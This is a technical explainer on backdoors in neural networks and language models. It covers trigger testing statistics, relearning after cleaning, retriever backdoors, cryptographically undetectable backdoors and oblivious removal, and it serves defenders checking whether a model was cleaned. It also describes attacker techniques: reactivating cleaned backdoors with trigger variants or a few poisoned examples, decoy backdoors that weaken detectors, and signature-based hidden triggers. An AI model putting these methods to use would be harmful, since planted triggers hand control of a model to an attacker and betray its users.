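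Language models are often tested with multiple-choice questions, which can miss damage to written answers. A multiple-choice question only checks whether the right option is the most likely one. If cleaning reduces the right option's probability from 90% to 40%, and the other three options get 20% each, the score does not change. Small errors matter more in a written answer because there are more places for them to occur. If cleaning adds a 0.1% chance that each word is bad, about 18% of 200-word answers will contain at least one bad word.

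Kim and colleagues measured how far each removal method shifted a model's next-word probabilities, using the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_w p(w)\,\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

Here $p(w)$ is the probability that the backdoored model gives to the next word $w$, and $q(w)$ is the probability after cleaning. On ordinary prompts, plain fine-tuning gave Gemma an average divergence of 0.54, although the model's ability scores improved slightly. The divergence would be the same if a model had been certain of a word and now gave it a probability of 58%. NEEDLE's average was 0.03. A shift is not necessarily harmful, but the fine-tuning result shows that a steady benchmark score is poor evidence that the answers have stayed the same. The owner should also compare written answers from before and after the cleaning.

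Removal can also weaken refusals, and averages can hide this. After plain fine-tuning, the share of dangerous requests that Gemma answered rose by only 1.4 points on average over six attacks, but the standard deviation was 12.9 points. The owner therefore needs to test the particular model, and to include harmless requests that sound dangerous in case it now refuses too much.

Improving one measure can worsen another. When Kim and colleagues applied NEEDLE to all 34 of Gemma's layers instead of only layers 12 to 34, the attack success rate for one insult backdoor fell from 3% to 0%. Dangerous answers also rose less, by 2.1 points instead of 5.8. But the loss of general ability grew from 0.2% to about 4%.

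### What 300 failed attacks establish

Suppose a known trigger fails on all 300 inputs the owner tries. If the true success rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest rate that would still produce it 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

If none of 300 trials succeeds, the owner can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after $n$ trials with no successes is about $3/n$, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 trials. A single success in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%.

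An attack success rate of 1% may still be too high, because an attacker who can keep sending the trigger would need 69 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once.

The calculation also depends on how the owner runs the trials:

- The inputs have to be independent. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested their green-car backdoor on 1,000 versions of three photographs. If all versions of a photograph give the same result, there are really only three trials, and three failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 63%.
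- Testing many triggers weakens the joint conclusion. If 20 triggers each fail 300 times, the owner can be 95% confident that all 20 rates are below 2%, not 1%.
- Cleaning until the model passes also weakens the result. A model with a true rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing one test of 300 trials. If five cleaning attempts all leave the rate at 1%, the chance that at least one passes is about 22%.

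The owner should also count how often the unwanted behaviour occurs without the trigger. After NEEDLE's edit, one Gemma model insulted users on 3% of prompts that contained "BadMagic" and on 3% of prompts that did not. The trigger apparently no longer made a difference, but the model still insulted some users.

These limits apply only to the triggers the owner tried. If an attacker planted ten trigger phrases and the owner knows one, the other nine could still work every time, even if the known phrase fails in a million tests.

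### Variants of a known trigger

After removal, the original trigger may fail while a slightly different one still works. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) found in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* that activity linked to the backdoor remained in cleaned models whose attack success rates were close to zero, and that small changes to the trigger could reactivate the backdoor.

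*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) tested three removal methods on images of traffic signs. The attacker could query the cleaned model without limit and use its outputs to adjust each image. The paper's own method kept attack success below 50% in only half of the tests. FT-SAM was about as vulnerable, and SAU was somewhat less so.

If the trigger is a phrase, the owner can try fragments, misspellings and translations of it. If it is a pattern in a picture, the owner can vary its position and brightness or have a program search for changes that produce the backdoor's behavior. The owner should run the same search on a model without the backdoor, if one is available, because adversarial changes can fool clean models too.

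### A test backdoor that disappeared while the original stayed

*Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) studied retrievers, which choose the documents a language model reads before it answers a question. The paper's backdoors made a retriever choose the wrong documents when a question contained the word "author".

To try to remove the backdoor, the researchers adapted BPO, a defence designed for image classifiers. They trained the retriever to respond to a trigger of their own, then trained it to ignore that trigger. In one version, their trigger always led to the same document. In a check on 512 training examples, that document ranked first 100% of the time after the first stage of training and 0% after the second, so they had completely removed their own backdoor.

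The original backdoor remained. The table gives answer quality on two sets of 1,000 questions, using F1, a score from 0 to 100 for how well the answers match the correct ones:

| Retriever | HotpotQA, ordinary | HotpotQA, with "author" | TriviaQA, ordinary | TriviaQA, with "author" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before BPO | 57.0 | 28.1 | 71.2 | 48.7 |
| After BPO, one shared document | 56.0 | 26.0 | 71.0 | 48.0 |
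| After BPO, various wrong documents | 53.6 | 27.5 | 70.6 | 47.7 |

Successful removal would have raised the scores with "author" close to the ordinary ones, but they fell slightly. Even these are the most favourable results, because the researchers chose the training length that gave the highest score with the trigger. On a different backdoored retriever, fine-tuning on 27,500 clean examples left gaps of 23 to 30 points, whether or not the researchers first removed the smallest 30% of the weights. They acknowledge that BPO may need to be better adapted to retrievers, so its result here is weak evidence about how well it works on images.

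The test backdoor disappeared because the defenders knew its trigger and trained directly against it. That training didn't have to change the weights that the original backdoor used. A fairer test would use several backdoors with different kinds of trigger and behaviour, and keep the triggers secret from whoever cleans the model. Even then, the original may be harder to remove because the attacker planted it earlier or in another way.

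A pass is therefore much less informative than a failure. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 50% chance that the cleaning removed the original backdoor. Suppose also that the test backdoor disappears 95% of the time when the original is gone and 80% of the time when it is not. A pass raises the owner's estimate only to 54% (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80)), while a failure lowers it to 20% (0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20)).

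Planting a second backdoor can also change the first. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) has a category for cases where the old trigger starts producing the new backdoor's behaviour. An owner who checked only for the old behaviour would wrongly conclude that the first backdoor was gone. This is another reason to plant test backdoors only in a copy, and to test the old trigger for both behaviours.

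### Relearning from one to ten pictures

Fine-tuning the model on clean data alone tests whether the backdoor returns by itself, as it did in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image model, where attack success dropped and then recovered. A harder test adds a few poisoned examples and measures how quickly the model relearns the backdoor.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, ran the harder test on image classifiers. They cleaned CIFAR-10 models that had learned backdoors from training data with 5% of the pictures poisoned. They then retrained the cleaned models for five passes over 1,000 pictures, of which one to ten were poisoned, depending on the attack. Restoring the backdoor took five poisoned pictures for BadNets and one for Blended, an attack that mixes faint noise into the whole picture.

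| Model | BadNets before retraining | BadNets after | Blended before retraining | Blended after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never had the backdoor | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 8.1% |
| Cleaned using the true trigger | 0.9% | 1.1% | 3.4% | 4.9% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 4.2% | 100% | 0.3% | 54.9% |
| I-BAU | 1.6% | 100% | 5.8% | 100% |
| FT-SAM | 2.1% | 100% | 2.0% | 78.9% |
| FST | 0.8% | 100% | 0.8% | 99.9% |
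| BTI-DBF, which reconstructs triggers | 1.1% | 100% | 0.0% | 99.8% |

Two other attacks gave similar results. Across all four attacks, the last five methods in the table reduced attack success to below 6%, but retraining then raised it to between 55% and 100%.

The first row is essential because any model will learn a backdoor from enough poisoned examples. Min and colleagues used only a few examples because ten BadNets pictures would have taught the backdoor to a clean model too. A group that trained its model in private may have no clean model for comparison. It could instead retrain two copies of the cleaned model, one with the old trigger and one with an unfamiliar trigger of the same kind. If the first copy learns its trigger much faster than the second, part of the original backdoor probably remains.

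These results matter for federated learning because training often continues after the model is cleaned. An attacker who is still participating could supply the few examples needed to restore the backdoor.

### Why the backdoor returns so quickly

In an earlier toy example, a planted change added 5 points to the score for "bird", and the backdoor worked as long as the change added more than 2. Suppose one cleaning method reduces the addition to 1.9 points and another reduces it to zero. The attack fails in both models, but retraining would bring it back by restoring just over 0.1 points in the first model, compared with more than 2 in the second.

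Min and colleagues found evidence of this in real networks by mixing the weights of the backdoored model, $W_0$, with those of a cleaned model, $W_1$:

$$W_t = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1$$

For models cleaned with the usual methods, attack success rose above 20% once the backdoored model made up more than half of the mixture. For models cleaned using the true trigger, attack success stayed low until the backdoored model's share exceeded 80%. The usual methods had stopped as soon as the attack no longer worked, which left the cleaned weights too close to the backdoored ones.

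Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization or PAM, pushes the weights further away. The defender reconstructs a likely trigger, adds it to clean pictures with correct labels, and solves

$$\min_W\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_{W+\rho d}(x_i),\, y_i\big), \qquad d = \frac{W_0 - W}{\lVert W_0 - W\rVert_2}$$

At each step, the defender moves a distance $\rho$ back towards the backdoored model, calculates the correction that training would make there, and applies it to the current weights $W$. The backdoor is stronger at that point, so the correction is larger. On CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was 2.2% after PAM and rose to only about 4.6% after retraining. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points. On Tiny ImageNet, attack success reached 7.5% after retraining, and accuracy fell by 4.9 points.

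An attacker who cannot retrain the cleaned model may still be able to exploit what is left of the backdoor. Min and colleagues trained a small network to add a faint pattern to each triggered picture so that the cleaned model would answer as its retrained copy did. This raised attack success by 66 points on average. Patterns made for one cleaning method worked about 32% of the time on models cleaned with other methods.

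Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, repeated the retraining test on three removal methods, including SAU. Attack success again rose above 80% in most cases. They consider PAM promising but argue that, because it relies on reconstructed triggers, it is limited against attacks whose features are hard to separate from those of clean pictures. They report that their own method, BI-BAU, keeps attack success low after such tests, but they designed both the method and the comparison.

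All these experiments used image models, and Min and colleagues left language models to future work. Owners of language models should still run the test, but they have less evidence about what a normal result looks like.

### The second scan

If the owner used Neural Cleanse to find a trigger and then trained the model to ignore it, running Neural Cleanse again mostly checks whether that training worked. A scanner that looks for a different sign of a backdoor is more informative. For a language model, the owner could try Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, which looks for memorised poisoned examples, unless the owner already used it to find the trigger.

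Weak cleaning can also make a backdoor harder to detect. In another experiment in *Backdoor in the Loop*, an attacker added a decoy backdoor to a retriever that already had a backdoor, then removed the decoy, using 80 training steps for each. The researchers then measured how well several detectors could separate questions with the original trigger from other questions, on a scale where 0 means guessing and 50 means perfect separation. Scores fell from 38.2 to 19.4 for a version of Neural Cleanse and from 46.5 to 29.3 for Spectral Signatures. The original backdoor still reduced answer quality about as much as before.

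These detectors classified individual questions rather than whole models, and only 30 of the 1,000 questions contained the trigger. But the experiment is a reason not to treat a weaker signal on a second scan as proof of removal, especially if the backdoor still returns after a little retraining.

### Signs of a failed removal

| Sign | Next step |
|---|---|
| A known trigger still works | Clean again with larger training steps, or with triggered examples that match the attack, such as requests for code |
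| The exact trigger fails, but a variant works | Train on some variants with correct answers and keep others for testing |
| The test backdoor survives | Change the method or its settings and start again from the uncleaned model |
| The old trigger produces the test backdoor's behaviour | Treat the original backdoor as still present and train directly against its trigger |
| The model relearns the old trigger much faster than an unfamiliar one | Train on the true trigger with correct labels, or try PAM if only a reconstruction is available |
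| One class or skill is much worse | Use gentler settings or more clean examples of that kind, then repeat all the tests |
| The model answers more dangerous requests | Use a method that protects refusals, or add safety training, then repeat all the tests |
| The second scan finds another trigger | Clean again and test both triggers |
| Repeated cleaning fails, or succeeds only by ruining the model | Retrain without the suspect data, return to a model saved before the attack, or reject the model |

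A model distilled into a new network on clean data, as an alternative to retraining, needs the same tests as a cleaned one, because a backdoor can survive distillation. Clean data normally lack the trigger, but Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, built a backdoor that still worked more than 96% of the time after distillation. Its trigger is based on a pattern that occurs naturally in many pictures, so the clean data contained it too.

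If the owner cannot retrain the model, whether to reject it depends on what the backdoor could do. A 1% success rate might be tolerable if the trigger makes a phone keyboard suggest a brand name, but not if it makes a coding agent run an attacker's commands.

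## Backdoors that no test can find, and removal without detection

Each scanner described so far looks for particular signs of a backdoor. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors would evade every practical scanner, including better ones than these, if the attacker controls enough of the training. They have also proved that a defender can sometimes remove such a backdoor without learning whether the model had one.

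### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a loan-approval model. The company plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by altering a few details, such as the last digits of the amount, and it can sell this service to applicants. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on ordinary applications, but it will almost never come across an altered one by chance.

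The formal definition compares a model $h$ from honest training with a model $\tilde h$ from the attacker's training. A tester $A$ examines one of them and outputs 1 if it judges the model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every practical tester,

$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\big| \le \mathrm{negl}(n)$$

Here $n$ sets the strength of the cryptography, and $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or any other power of $1/n$ as $n$ grows. A tester counts as practical if its running time grows no faster than some power of $n$. A tester with unlimited time might still succeed.

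The two probabilities are the tester's detection rate and its false-alarm rate. A scanner that flagged 88% of models with such a backdoor would therefore also flag almost exactly 88% of clean models. If an owner thought there was a 5% chance of a backdoor before the scan, the chance would still be 5% after a clean result.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if testers who can only try inputs and see the answers cannot detect it. White-box undetectability is a stronger guarantee, under which even testers who can also read all the weights cannot detect the backdoor.

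### A signature checker inside the model

The black-box result uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a private key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

The backdoored model treats a few minor details of each input as a possible signature and checks whether it is valid. Ordinary inputs fail the check and get the usual answer. The attacker can sign any input by changing those details, and so choose the model's answer.

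Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can add such a backdoor to any model, assuming that unforgeable digital signatures exist. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Reading the weights doesn't help, because the model contains only the public key. Seeing other signed inputs doesn't help either, so a filter that blocked every known triggered input would not stop new ones.

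However, the owner may still be able to tell from the weights that the model contains a signature checker. They would then know about the backdoor and could try to remove it, even though they couldn't trigger it.

Fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor. The same paper proves that anyone can convert a network into one that gives the same answers but that gradient descent, the usual training method, cannot change. The new network has one extra layer and enough redundancy that altering any single weight leaves the output the same. Gradient descent measures the effect of each weight separately, so every gradient is zero and the weights stay as they are. An owner who tried to fine-tune such a network would probably notice that nothing happened. The proof does not cover other methods, such as pruning.

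*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) tried the signature method on image classification. The attack worked, but checking the signatures added considerable computation.

### Tampering only with the random numbers

The white-box result is more alarming but covers far fewer models. It applies to networks with a single hidden layer of fixed, random weights, where training adjusts only how that layer's outputs are combined into an answer.

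The attacker runs the prescribed training on the prescribed data but draws the random numbers from a rigged source. These numbers contain a hidden pattern, and the secret key is a small change to an input that exploits it. Adding the key flips the sign of every hidden feature, which reverses the answer. For one kind of network, telling the rigged numbers from ordinary random ones would require solving problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers already rely on the difficulty of these problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. For a second kind, the proof that the rigged numbers are hard to detect relies on the difficulty of finding a faint, sparse pattern in random data.

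This backdoor is easy to copy. Anyone who sees an input both with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to get the key, then use it on any other input.

A server could plant this backdoor and still prove that it ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data, unless the proof also covered its random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest having several servers generate the numbers together, which works as long as at least one of them is honest. A group that trains under secure multi-party computation could do the same.

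Most modern networks go on to train all of their layers, and the 2022 paper leaves open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor could survive that. Later work has extended the theory in several directions:

- Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) extended white-box undetectability to broader classes of neural networks and to language models, but *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that their main tool, a strong form of program scrambling called indistinguishability obfuscation, remains impractical.
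- Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a language model, so that nobody without the key can find a trigger even by reading the weights. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), this does not fully hide the existence of the backdoor.
- *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* itself works towards undetectable backdoors in pre-trained image classifiers.
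- *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a stronger, statistical form of white-box undetectability, which does not depend on limits to the tester's computing power.

### Why poisoned data are a different matter

The attackers in these proofs choose the weights or the random numbers. The theorems do not show that someone who only contributes poisoned examples could plant an undetectable backdoor, and Goldwasser and colleagues think that data poisoning would probably be detectable. The theorems also do not show that scanners fail against the attacks people use today. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, for example, caught most of the backdoors in its tests.

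Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if a model can learn a secret trigger rule from poisoned labels, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it too. Suppose an attacker uses 10,000 labelled examples to teach a model which inputs are triggers. A defender with 10,000 labelled examples of his own can run the same training on a fresh model and see which inputs activate the backdoor. This gives him a copy of the rule about as accurate as the one in the attacker's model.

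Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. One rule checked whether the number in a single secret position was at least 512. The other multiplied all 16 numbers by secret values, added the results with wrap-around at 1,024, and checked whether the total was at least 512. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four models with 10,000 triggered examples, where guessing would score 50%:

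| Secret rule | Attacker's model on its training inputs | Attacker's model on new inputs | Defender's copy on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position | 90% to 94% | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| All 16 positions | 82% to 87% | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

The defender could not reconstruct the harder rule, but the attacker gained no usable backdoor from it, because the attacker's model memorised most of its training examples and learned nothing that worked on new inputs.

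The proof assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which can be hard to get. In another experiment, where the backdoor required several phrases to appear together, Kaneko used an existing trigger-reconstruction tool to propose likely inputs. With one or two phrases, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The theorem also covers only reconstructing the trigger rule, and does not guarantee that a scanner will detect the backdoor or that retraining will remove it.

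How much Kaneko's result helps depends on the form of private training. In secure multi-party training, owners supply only data, so the result covers them unless they design the inputs, and not just the labels, around a secret key. In federated learning, a participant who enlarges his update can choose the new weights directly, so the result doesn't cover him unless he has to prove that he trained correctly. But none of these papers plants a cryptographic backdoor through federated averaging. The attacker would have to fit the backdoor into the shared network, and later honest updates might damage it. A dishonest server fits the 2022 theorems best because it can edit the whole model.

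### Removing a backdoor nobody has found

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing your hands without first checking for germs. Washing removes any germs and does no harm if there are none. The paper's method builds on work from the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors.

The simplest case is a linear function on bits. Such a function adds up certain bits of its input, with $1+1=0$. For any inputs $x$ and $r$, it satisfies

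$$f(x) = f(x+r) + f(r)$$

where $x+r$ adds the two inputs bit by bit. The two copies of $f(r)$ on the right cancel out. For example, let $f$ add the first and third bits. If $x$ is 101 and $r$ is 011, then $x+r$ is 110. Both $f(110)$ and $f(011)$ are 1, and they add up to 0, which is the correct value of $f(101)$.

Now suppose a model computes such a function on much longer inputs and is wrong on 1% of them. The attacker chose that 1%, and it includes the input $x$ that the user cares about. Running the model on $x$ always gives the wrong answer, so the defender draws $r$ at random, runs the model on $x+r$ and $r$, and adds the two outputs.

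Since $r$ is random, $x+r$ is equally likely to be any input, and so is $r$. Each answer is therefore wrong with probability 1%, and the chance that at least one of them is wrong is at most 2%. This holds for every $x$, because the attacker had to choose which inputs the model gets wrong before the defender drew $r$.

The defender can repeat this with new values of $r$ and take a majority vote. For an odd number of votes $k$, the chance of a wrong result is at most

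$$\sum_{j>k/2}\binom{k}{j}(0.02)^j(0.98)^{k-j}$$

With three votes, that is about 0.12%; with five, about 0.008%; and with eleven, about one in 37 million. Eleven votes require asking the model 22 questions. The defender doesn't need the weights or the trigger, so the method would work just as well against a backdoor that no test can find.

The 2022 paper proposed a simpler defence, which averages the model's answers over slightly altered versions of the input. This works only if the trigger changes the input by much less than the defender's alterations do. An attacker who knows the size of the alterations can corrupt every input near $x$. Random self-correction avoids this problem because each question, taken by itself, is unrelated to $x$.

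### Which functions this covers

The 2024 paper proves versions of this result for three kinds of function:

- Some functions on bits are combinations of linear patterns that each carry substantial weight. Functions that depend on only a few bits and shallow decision trees are examples. The defender questions the suspect model to find the important patterns, then estimates their weights from trusted examples. The result is an entire new model that owes almost nothing to the attacker's choices.
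- For functions close to linear on ordinary numbers, $x+r$ might fall outside the range of valid inputs. The defender instead picks two random points on a line through $x$, extends the line through the model's answers, and takes the median of several attempts.
- For functions close to a polynomial of degree $d$, the defender does the same with $d+1$ points and fits a curve.

The methods for ordinary numbers magnify small errors. In the basic linear version, getting within $\delta$ of the right answer requires a model that is usually accurate to within $\delta/(20n)$, where $n$ is the number of input values. With 1,000 values, the model has to be 20,000 times as accurate as the final answer. For polynomials of degree $d$, the error can grow by a factor of about $(nd^2)^d$. With 100 values and degree 2, that factor is 160,000, ignoring a constant.

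The guarantee also requires the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest random sample. In addition, the true answers must belong to one of these families, and the inputs must be spread evenly over a known range. The defender usually has to assume this second condition, but it concerns the task, so the attacker can't violate it by tampering with the model.

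General image classifiers and language models don't meet the second condition. Nobody knows a formula that gives the label of one photograph from the labels of random others, and adding two photographs usually doesn't produce a meaningful photograph. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for functions with no structure, querying a suspect model takes about as much work as training a new one from random examples. They call their results preliminary evidence that similar techniques might one day work on real models.

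### When a defence is possible in principle

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when a defender can recognise a triggered input as it arrives. They describe a game:

1. The attacker chooses an original function and the distribution of its inputs.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker changes the function's answer on the trigger, and may change it on other inputs, as long as the changes affect at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
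4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the changed function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

With unlimited computing time, the best success rate a defender can guarantee is

$$\max\Big(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\Big)$$

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every possible combination of answers. The symbol $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The defence works well if the attacker changes few inputs and the class isn't very flexible.

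The defender labels a random sample of inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from the sample, and uses the new function to predict the output on the input being checked. The defender repeats this with several samples, and if most of the predictions disagree with the suspect function, the input is probably the trigger. The samples must be small enough to usually miss the changed inputs. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, each sample can contain about 200,000 inputs. The proof guarantees a success rate of about 98.5% for a class with a VC dimension of 1,000, but nothing better than guessing at a dimension of one million. Large neural networks are very flexible, so the guarantee is of little use for them unless $\varepsilon$ is extremely small.

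Decision trees sometimes allow a much simpler defence. A decision tree sorts each input through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches an answer, called a leaf. If inputs are evenly distributed, changing an answer reached after three questions affects an eighth of all inputs, which the owner would notice. To stay hidden, a backdoor must therefore change an answer reached only after many questions. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a million needs 30 questions or more, so the defender can reject those inputs.

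In practice, defenders have limited computing time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for every class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small computer circuits. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no efficient method can protect every possible network. But in that proof the attacker also designs the original function and scrambles its code, so the result doesn't show that networks from ordinary training are indefensible.

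Assuming a random trigger favors the defender, since real attackers choose their own. Christiano and colleagues need this assumption because an attacker who knew the trigger from the start could make the original and changed functions look alike. The 2024 paper on removal lets the attacker choose the input, but it requires the task to have a simple structure.

### Hopeless, or a reason to work on something else?

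Theory largely supports the view that checking a model from an untrusted company after training is hopeless. Goldwasser and colleagues wrote in 2022 that anyone who uses a classifier from such a company has to accept the risk of a backdoor. No known method provably removes an undetectable backdoor from a general neural network.

That conclusion is too broad for a group whose members train a model together. Their most likely attacker is a participant who supplies poisoned data, and Kaneko's result suggests that he can't rely on cryptography to protect his trigger. Scanning and cleaning are still worthwhile against him, though neither is guaranteed to work.

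The other reading is that defenders should put more effort into removal and into controlling who trains the model. I find the case for control more convincing, because provable removal still works only for functions much simpler than the models people want to clean. A group can already generate its random numbers jointly, require proof that the server combined the updates correctly, and compare the released model with the one that training produced. These steps would deny a dishonest server the access that the undetectable backdoors require, without making anyone reveal their data.
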